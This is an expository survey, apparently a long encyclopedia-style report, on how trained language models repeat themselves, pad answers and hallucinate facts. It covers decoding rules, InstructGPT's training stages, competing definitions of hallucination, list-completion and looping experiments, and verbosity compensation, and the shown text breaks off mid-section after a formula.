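# Overproduction and hallucination in trained large language models

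## How a trained language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The answers are usually fluent and often right, but a fully trained model can still repeat itself, pad a reply, keep generating text after the answer is complete, or present an invented fact in the same tone as a real one. Researchers call these invented facts hallucinations.

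The same generation loop produces both good and bad answers, so a model can overproduce or hallucinate without any part of it malfunctioning.

### Picking the next token

The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes. The network outputs a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability, even one that would be absurd there. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this as a likely reason why picking tokens at random according to these probabilities can lead to incoherent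 text.

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the text ends when the software picks it. At each step, the model divides probability between this token and all the tokens that would continue the text, so stopping is a prediction like any other. Operators usually also set a length limit in case the software never picks the end-of-sequence token.

A decoding rule determines how a token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Suppose someone has asked a model for the capital of Australia, and the reply so far is "Canberra." The table gives made-up probabilities for five candidate next tokens (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands), and then each candidate's chance of being chosen under four decoding rules.

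| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (end of sequence) | 40% | 100% | 61% | 29% | 50% |
| It | 24% | 0% | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| The | 16% | 0% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| Australia | 12% | 0% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Sydney | 8% | 0% | 2% | 13% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so here the reply ends. Plain random sampling uses the model's own probabilities and ends the reply four times in ten. Temperature changes the shape of the distribution before sampling. The software divides each raw score $u_i$ by a number $t$ and then applies the softmax:

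$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

Sampling at temperature $t$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At $t=0.5$ each probability is squared, so 0.40 becomes 0.16, and dividing that by the sum of the five squares, 0.264, gives 61%. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 shift it towards the unlikely ones.

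Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, removes the unlikely tokens. The software adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until the total reaches $p$. It then discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of the ones it kept so that they sum to 1. With $p=0.75$, the first two tokens total 64%, so the software also keeps "The", which brings the total to 80%. Dividing each kept probability by 0.8 gives the last column. Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number of tokens whatever their probabilities.

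All five columns of numbers come from the same model, yet the probability that the reply stops after the correct answer ranges from 29% to 100%. The table also can't show whether "Sydney", in the last row, might begin a true remark (Sydney is the larger city) or a false one (Sydney was the capital until 1927, although Parliament actually sat in Melbourne until then).

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that always aiming for the most probable text works poorly for long open-ended passages. The researchers used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year with 762 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to generate 5,000 passages from the openings of web documents. Each passage ran until an end-of-document token or 200 tokens. One decoding method they tested was beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks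 for the most probable overall. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of the same Mexican university over and over. Part of the reason is a feedback loop. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition raised the model's probability of repeating the phrase again. With 64 or more candidates, the most probable continuation was no text at all, and GPT-2 stopped right after the prompt.

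Sampling from the full distribution instead made the story incoherent, and the unicorns became "Bolivian Cavalleros." Each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that a long passage will include some, and each one becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling to cut off this tail. Unlike top-k, it adapts the cutoff to the context. Sometimes one token has nearly all the probability and sometimes a thousand are reasonable, so a fixed $k$ will keep too many tokens in the first case or too few in the second.

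It was unclear why dropping low-probability tokens works until Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) published *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the distribution of real text. This does not rule out fluent falsehoods. People do write wrong dates, for example, so a wrong date can also have a nonzero probability.

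### GPT-3, a machine for continuing text

The probabilities come from training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides training into pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Pre-training uses most of the data and computing power. The model processes an enormous collection of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 40%, the penalty is 0.92, and if it gave it 8%, the penalty is 2.53. The penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true or whether anyone asked for it. Pre-training produces base models, which Huang and colleagues call "completion machines".

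GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is a base model with 175 billion parameters. Users got it to perform a task by writing the task into the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. This worked surprisingly often, but GPT-3 sometimes continued the prompt with similar requests instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example. When the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and then the same request for relativity, the big bang and evolution.

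GPT-3's output is a rather good continuation of the prompt. A line like that, alone on a web page, probably belongs to a list of exercises or essay topics, and the next line would be another item. GPT-3 kept the verb, the child and the popular science theme. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the model in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The output is useless as an answer because it gives the user four more questions instead of answering the first.

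Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog with three further requests for stories, and to a question about Python code with four multiple-choice options. They chose the prompts to illustrate the problem but did not select among the outputs. They also note that GPT-3 could do these tasks if the prompt was careful enough, so the problem came less from what the model had learned than from what it had been trained to do.

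### InstructGPT and the later stages of training

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after the two further stages of training, and the paper by Ouyang and colleagues is the standard account of these stages. They took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

In supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. The model then trained on these answers much as it had trained on web text, by raising the probability of each next token. The difference was that an answer now followed each question and ended where its writer had stopped.

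Reinforcement learning drops the imitation of a given text. Ouyang and colleagues first had labelers rank between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model $r_\theta$ minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

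where $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a labeler prefers either response. A lead of one point means 73%.

The language model then generates whole responses to prompts, 31,000 of them in this case, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it to maximise

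$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E\big[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first expectation is the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The second is taken over pre-training text and keeps the model from losing abilities it already had.

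The target at this stage is a prediction of what labelers prefer. This is closer to what users want than web text is, but it still differs from truth because labelers can't mark down false statements they miss. OpenAI also deliberately had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

When asked about the moon landing, InstructGPT replied in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. The smaller model can hardly contain more knowledge, so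 its advantage must come mainly from being trained toward a different target. The labelers were largely the people who had supplied the training data, which could have biased the result, but a separate group who had supplied none showed similar preferences.

The paper also reports how often the models hallucinated on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a document or answering questions about a given passage, where the output should contain only information from the input. Labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's on these tasks. Summarization and closed question answering accounted for under 7% of the customer prompts that the labelers categorised, so these rates cover only a small share of how people used the models and do not apply to questions asked without a source.

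OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports hallucination rates, pooled over model sizes, of 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the model that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. On this measure, the last stage of training roughly doubled the hallucination rate, even though people preferred the resulting outputs. The reason is unclear. In their toxicity tests, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model might be giving very short or degenerate responses. A plausible guess is that this also explains the 8% rate, since a model that adds little has few opportunities to make things up.

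### Overproduction

InstructGPT sometimes treated false premises as true and hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 gave a nonsensical answer about tasting enlightenment, then wrote a new question and answered that too. InstructGPT wrote that "some experts" believe eating a sock brings the brain out of its meditative state, added other theories, and ended by stating that no hard evidence supports any of them. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed unpredictable factors at length before stating that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility.

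Overproduction here means output beyond what the model knows or the reader needs. It is not an established term in the literature. It covers GPT-2 looping on the name of a university, GPT-3 writing itself a second question, the padding around the pumpkin, and the invented experts. These faults have different causes, and fixing one may not fix another. In each case, a shorter text or a plain "I don't know" would have been better.

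Invented experts are the hardest to notice because they look just like real ones, whereas a reader sees a loop at once and soon tires of padding.

### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" has no agreed definition, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the share of papers defining it has fallen steadily since 2021. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term entered the study of generated text through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then adopted it for any part of a summary that the document did not support. In both fields the model worked from a source text. Chatbots often have none, and the term now also covers false statements about the world.

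The older division sorts hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source but does not contradict it. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. Alansari and Luqman point out that such an addition may well be true.

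The newer division, which Huang and colleagues introduced for large language models, is based on what the output fails to match. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In one of their examples, the user asks the model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model answers that the capital is Paris. A factuality hallucination does not match real-world facts. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this type "fact-conflicting" and quotes a model that named Urraca of Castile, instead of Dulce of Barcelona, as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

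The categories in one division do not correspond neatly to those in the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model says 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt, and under the older scheme it is an intrinsic hallucination.

The surveys disagree about whether such cases should count as hallucinations. The sharpest dispute is over errors that match the model's training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked later about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the Games. By the definitions of Huang and Zhang, this is a hallucination because it conflicts with real-world facts. *HalluLens* instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the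 input or the training data, and redefines "extrinsic" to mean the latter. The Tokyo answer is consistent with the training data, so under this definition it is only a failure of factuality. The paper's own example of an extrinsic hallucination is a model describing the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

Their distinction matters in practice because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it a current document would fix the Tokyo answer. The distinction is hard to apply, however, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the data included Wikipedia and by asking about things they made up themselves. This works for a test but would not settle most disputed answers.

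The surveys also differ on claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination so that the standard is clear, though they concede that others object. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim "unknown" and count only false claims. The meanings of labels vary between papers too. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), "intrinsic" refers to internal inconsistency in the output.

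Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions of hallucination by making the assumptions behind each one explicit. An evaluator must specify a reference world (a document, a database, the facts as of some date), what part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence and true if the real world does. The scheme leaves evaluators to decide which reference is right for a given use.

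In this report, a hallucination is plausible content that is presented as fact but is false or not supported by the source. This definition is deliberately broad, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. The 21% rate for InstructGPT counts any addition that the source doesn't support, even if it is true. A quiz without a source counts wrong answers, which the model may have invented or repeated from errors in its training data.

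## Lists of facts longer than the model's knowledge

The Olympic rings have five colours. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave language models a text that opened with "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and the number 1, and let them continue the list. A model that names all five colours still has twenty lines left. Most of the models kept going with wrong or repeated answers rather than stopping or changing the subject.

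Ivgi and colleagues call these outputs fallback behaviours, meaning what a model produces when it can't continue correctly. They identify three: repetition, degenerate text (text that follows a repetitive pattern or rephrases what came before) and hallucination. They claim that all three come from epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge) and that stronger models fall back on more complex behaviours.

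### Twenty-five planets

Most of the experiments use TriviaFacts, a set of 95 list questions that the researchers selected by hand from nearly 300. Each question has at most 15 answers, all common knowledge. Qampari contributes 100 list questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as which manga Ryoichi Ikegami drew. FakeQampari puts made-up names into the Qampari questions, so no answer can be correct. BioGeneration asks for biographies of 25 people at each of five levels of fame.

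Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight had the same training data and procedure, so they give the cleanest comparison across sizes. The other model families were OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Ivgi and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions, which had supervised fine-tuning like InstructGPT's. They used greedy decoding for most of the list questions and sampled the biographies at a temperature of 0.5.

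A program split each list into items and labelled them. An item's first appearance counted as correct if it closely matched a reference answer, and as a hallucination if it did not. Any later appearance counted as a repetition, whether or not the item was true. This is one model's response to a prompt for 25 planets in our solar system:

| Items | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune | Correct |
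| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | Hallucinated |
| 14–25 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Pallas, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas | Repeated |

After item 25 the model wrote out the prompt again and started over from Mercury.

Astronomers once classified all five hallucinated answers as planets, Pluto until 2006 and the other four in the early nineteenth century. In this study, a "hallucination" is any wrong answer, including one that reflects real knowledge of the subject.

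### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

On TriviaFacts, larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, fewer repetitions and more hallucinations than smaller ones. The same trend held for OLMo and Llama 2, and on the Qampari questions. On FakeQampari, where every answer is wrong, hallucinations made up about 15% of the items from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from the larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell. No Pythia model avoided giving false answers, for instance by responding that the person was unknown.

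Longer training had a similar effect. The developers of Pythia saved copies of each model during pre-training, so Ivgi and colleagues could test earlier versions of the same model on the same questions. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mostly repeated itself. Later versions gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

Instruction tuning shifted the models in the same direction, except for Llama 3 70B. Its tuned version gave fewer items of every kind because it more often ended the list early or moved to another topic. But the hallucinated share of its items stayed about the same, rising only slightly.

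Ivgi and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that didn't request a particular number, such as "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", to check whether the number 25 in the original prompt had forced these results. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2, or about one new hallucination for every two repetitions that disappeared. These prompts only partly remove the pressure to continue. Base models rarely produce an end-of-sequence token, because pre-training often uses sequences of a fixed length, so they mainly end a list by changing the subject.

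The biographies had no required length either. For very obscure people, larger Pythia models made more statements, and a larger share of them were false. This result is less secure than the one for lists because GPT-3.5 checked the statements against Wikipedia. It also partly conflicts with an earlier finding by the checking method's developers that larger models in a family were generally more precise.

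### Trading repetition for invention

Random sampling is the standard remedy for repetitive text. Ivgi and colleagues sampled five lists per question from Pythia-12B at several temperatures. Higher temperatures produced fewer repetitions, but also more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. Top-p sampling showed the same pattern.

Sampling may lose correct answers simply because it doesn't always pick the most likely token. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at temperature 1 misses it almost half the time. The sampled list is more varied but less accurate, and its errors are harder to see.

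A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that are already in the text, can cause the same trade. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested one on Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. With a strong penalty of 1.30, the E4B model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program, and its syntax got worse as it went. Rust programs often repeat the command `writeln!`. Once the penalty had made that command less likely, the model switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. The penalty also affected refusals, which came out as "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 did not damage the code.

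Telling models to be careful did not help either. Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to complete each list with "facts you are sure of" and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of the models hallucinated more than they had without the instruction. The researchers suggest that the models were, in some sense, sure of the facts they invented. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction began with "Complete the following list", and some models did try harder to complete it.

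For the base models, the researchers put three finished lists before each question to show that a list could end early. One example listed Phobos and Deimos as the moons of Mars and then changed topic. With these examples, Pythia and OLMo changed topic only slightly more often and still hallucinated more than seven items per list on average. Pythia-410M usually wrote a list of about five facts and then repeated that list indefinitely, which looked like a success until the researchers read the output.

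Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 did much better, leaving up to 20 of the 25 lines unfilled on average. This is hard to reconcile with Ivgi and colleagues' conclusion that fallback behaviours are unavoidable under uncertainty. They leave open whether further training on human preferences could teach models to stop, and training that rewards abstention is now an active area of research.

### The order within one output

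The planet list goes from correct answers to wrong ones and then to repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues found this order in most outputs from every model they tested. To check that it was not chance, they calculated the fraction of neighbouring pairs in which the second item was at the same stage as the first or a later one. The planet list scores 1 because it never goes back a stage. The same 25 labels in random order would score about 0.67 on average. Across 14 models, with two sets of questions and a repeat with sampling, the real lists scored higher than shuffled ones, with p-values below $10^{-8}$.

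The test makes the pattern look stronger than it is. A repetition can't come first in a model's list, because there is nothing yet to repeat, but it can come first in a shuffled one. Correct answers also run out, so at least ten of the 25 items on TriviaFacts must be wrong or repeated, and a model that starts with its most likely answers will tend to put the correct ones first. The finding that new wrong answers usually come before repetitions is more informative, because a model could just as well return to "Mercury" at item 9. The model in the example listed Pluto and four asteroids first.

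Labels for whole items miss degenerate text, in which the wording repeats although each item is new. Ivgi and colleagues measured this with a diversity score:

$$\text{DiversityScore}(x)=\frac{\text{number of different tokens in }x}{\text{total number of tokens in }x}$$

The text "Vesta is a planet. Ceres is a planet. Pallas is a planet." has 15 tokens if each word and full stop is one token. Seven are distinct (the three names, "is", "a", "planet" and the full stop), so the score is 7/15, or 0.47. Counted fact by fact, the text has three hallucinations and no repetition. A fourth sentence of the same kind, with a new name, would lower the score to 8/20, or 0.40.

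Diversity scores are only comparable between texts of similar length, since every long text reuses common words. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score between 0.7 and 0.8. The model-generated biographies lost diversity much faster, and those from the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky shows the gradual change. It began with her nationality and her best-known films, which were correct. It then named two older brothers, whom the fact-check labelled as hallucinated. Next it listed her films again in slightly different words, and then it repeated earlier sentences exactly. The model produced an end-of-sequence token only after that.

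### What keeps a loop going

Researchers studied repetition well before they worried much about hallucinated facts. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 continued a news item about stranded whales by stating four times in two sentences that the number had risen by more than 50 per cent. Greedy decoding ended in repetition in 74% of their continuations, according to *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026). Holtzman and colleagues also found a feedback loop in repetition that held even for phrases of random tokens, so it can't depend entirely on what a phrase means.

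Copying from the context is the best-supported explanation for this. Language models contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. This helps the model predict text that repeats an unusual name. In the planet list, "Ceres" follows "Vesta" at items 14 and 15, so an induction head would favour "Ceres" the next time "Vesta" appears. From item 19, the list does cycle through Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno in that order, but nobody traced the heads in this output.

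Once a loop starts, each repetition makes further copying more likely. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a test in which the input repeated one sentence. The probability of each next token in the sentence quickly levelled off near its maximum, leaving almost no chance of a different continuation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an account in which induction heads come to outweigh the other heads and dominate the output.

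Induction heads are only part of the mechanism. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the locations of induction heads and of individual neurons that respond to repeated text. In Gemma-2B, both were concentrated in some of the same layers, but in a Pythia and a Llama model their locations did not match well.

Another explanation for repetition is the training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training text and repetition in its output. When they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training, the model produced much less degenerate text. This is good evidence that the data matter.

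Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from random pairs of tokens, always took the most likely next token, and let each model see only the last two tokens. For Pythia-160M, 43% of the starting pairs led to a token that then repeated forever, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, which is similar in size and was trained on the same text. The setting is very artificial, and a short piece of text before the two tokens can change the result, so these percentages do not predict how often either model loops in use.

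### Loops in newer models

Repetition became less of a problem as models grew and training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues ran open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 words or tokens in a row appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

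Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was trained on QwQ-32B's outputs but looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. In one case, the small model kept restating how to form a two-letter word and made no progress on the problem. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the start of the loop, it carried on with the problem. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the small model's responses remained much longer than QwQ-32B's.

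Large commercial models also loop, although rarely. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division, square roots and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped on 62% of them. With their reasoning modes on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, mostly by repeating digits. Neither looped on AIME problems or on a sample of graduate-level questions. Both models date from 2025 and have several successors.

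The closest recent counterpart to the planet list comes from Lazaridis and colleagues, who gave four Gemma 4 models eight prompts for lists of facts, including the 88 constellations, the original 151 Pokémon and the episodes of *The Wire*. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7, 51 of the 512 outputs looped. The smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations with its reasoning mode off. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", though still numbered correctly.

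They then tried to remove the loops by editing the networks. Reversing the effect of a single neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs they had used to find that neuron. On 96 new outputs, the same change reduced loops only from six to four. Edits to all four models, some involving many more neurons, cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new outputs.

Giving the models more room to write did not supply any missing facts. With the extra room, the two largest models sometimes went into what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, returning to the same uncertain fact, such as the title of one episode, for thousands of tokens. They wrote "I must be hallucinating" or "Let me start over", and often continued until they reached the length limit. A simple count of repeated text misses many of these failures because the wording keeps changing.

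### Whether uncertainty is the cause

Ivgi and colleagues chose questions to create uncertainty but did not measure it inside the models. The planet prompt does not necessarily create ignorance. A model that has named all eight planets has nothing left to recall, but it learned in pre-training to continue text, even when the text falsely implies that there are 25 planets. FakeQampari has a similar weakness.

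The Gemma results avoid this problem because there are 88 constellations. Lazaridis and colleagues also asked the same models for all US states and all chemical elements, and none of the 128 outputs looped. The list of elements is longer than the list of constellations, so length alone does not cause looping. The most likely explanation is that the models knew the elements better, but the study used only two control prompts.

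Pipis and colleagues show how a gap in learning could produce a loop. Suppose that in the training data the next step is a useful one with probability $1-p$ and a return to an earlier point with probability $p$. The return is easy to learn. The useful step depends on the problem, and the model can't tell which of $n$ candidates is right. The best it can do is to give each candidate a probability of

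$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

and to give the return its full probability $p$. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each candidate gets 14% and the return gets 30%. Greedy decoding goes back every time, even though the training data moved forward 70% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had to find a path through a diagram with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases. At higher temperatures it looped far less but succeeded only about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Pipis and colleagues do not apply this to lists of facts, but their results closely resemble those of Ivgi and colleagues' temperature experiment. In both cases the model lacks the right answer, greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and sampling replaces some of that repetition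 with guesses.

The real reasoning models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% of those at the easiest. Difficulty is only a rough stand-in for uncertainty, but the difference is in the direction Ivgi and colleagues would predict.

Other evidence fits their claim less well. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. Most openings like these have many acceptable continuations, so it is hard to see what fact the model was missing. The model also assigned high probabilities to the repeating text from its first cycle. When the researchers put two copies of the same text into the prompt, the probabilities started lower and became high after about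 two cycles. Some attention heads were active in both cases and others in only one, which suggests that repetition has more than one mechanism.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that sentences with a higher initial probability are more likely to repeat. Greedy decoding selects for high probability, so it tends to produce the sentences that repeat most easily, and this can happen even when the model doesn't lack knowledge.

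Ivgi and colleagues partly answer this by noting that uncertainty inside the model might not show in its output probabilities, because a fallback could raise the probability of certain tokens once it takes over. This is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test. Mahaut and Franzon's measurements do not rule out this possibility, since they begin at the first token of the loop and provide little information about how the model got there.

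Duan and colleagues studied what happens just before a reasoning model starts repeating whole statements. Words such as "But" and "Wait" first became unusually frequent, at points where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens. The sentences then began to repeat in meaning while the wording still varied. Once exact repetition began, nearly all the probability went to a single token at each step. Loops of digits seemed instead to arise mainly from long calculations that filled the context.

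A lack of knowledge is probably one cause of loops, but not the only one. The link to hallucination is even weaker, because part of the tradeoff between repetition and hallucination follows from how the study labels items. Once a model has used up the correct answers, any further item must be either a repetition or a new wrong answer. If the list continues, fewer repetitions mean more hallucinations, whatever is happening inside the model.

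## Long answers to short questions

Models overproduce even when a question has a short answer and the prompt asks for a short reply. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) tested 14 models on 2,359 questions whose reference answers had one to three words. The instructions were to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible". In four of the five datasets, the answer was in a long text supplied with the question, such as a research paper or a whole book. The fifth used exam questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, with the options given only as hints. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, all of which now have several successors.

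### Verbosity compensation

Zhang and colleagues describe a fault they call verbosity compensation, in which a model is asked to be concise but gives a response that could be shorter without losing information. The name comes from a comparison with people who talk around a question when they are unsure. Since no reference answer had more than three words, the researchers counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. This rule worked in the 30 samples they checked from each dataset. However, it counts a wrong answer of four words as verbose even if no word could be removed.

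They then read verbose responses that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
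| Extra detail | Which NFL player has the best time over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", with the quotation marks |

The mix of types varied widely. On MMLU, 68% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose errors repeated the question, while on research papers its most common type was listing several answers (48%). Only verbose errors were sorted by type, so these shares don't cover padding around correct answers.

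Every model gave some verbose responses on every dataset. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose responses, at 14%. GPT-4o averaged 29%, ranging from 15% on MMLU to 50% on books and film scripts. Mistral 7B's five rates average 54%, although the paper prints the mean as 74%.

Verbose responses were also less accurate. The score was recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the response, and the researchers compared its average for the two groups:

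$$\Delta=\text{mean recall of concise responses}-\text{mean recall of verbose responses}$$

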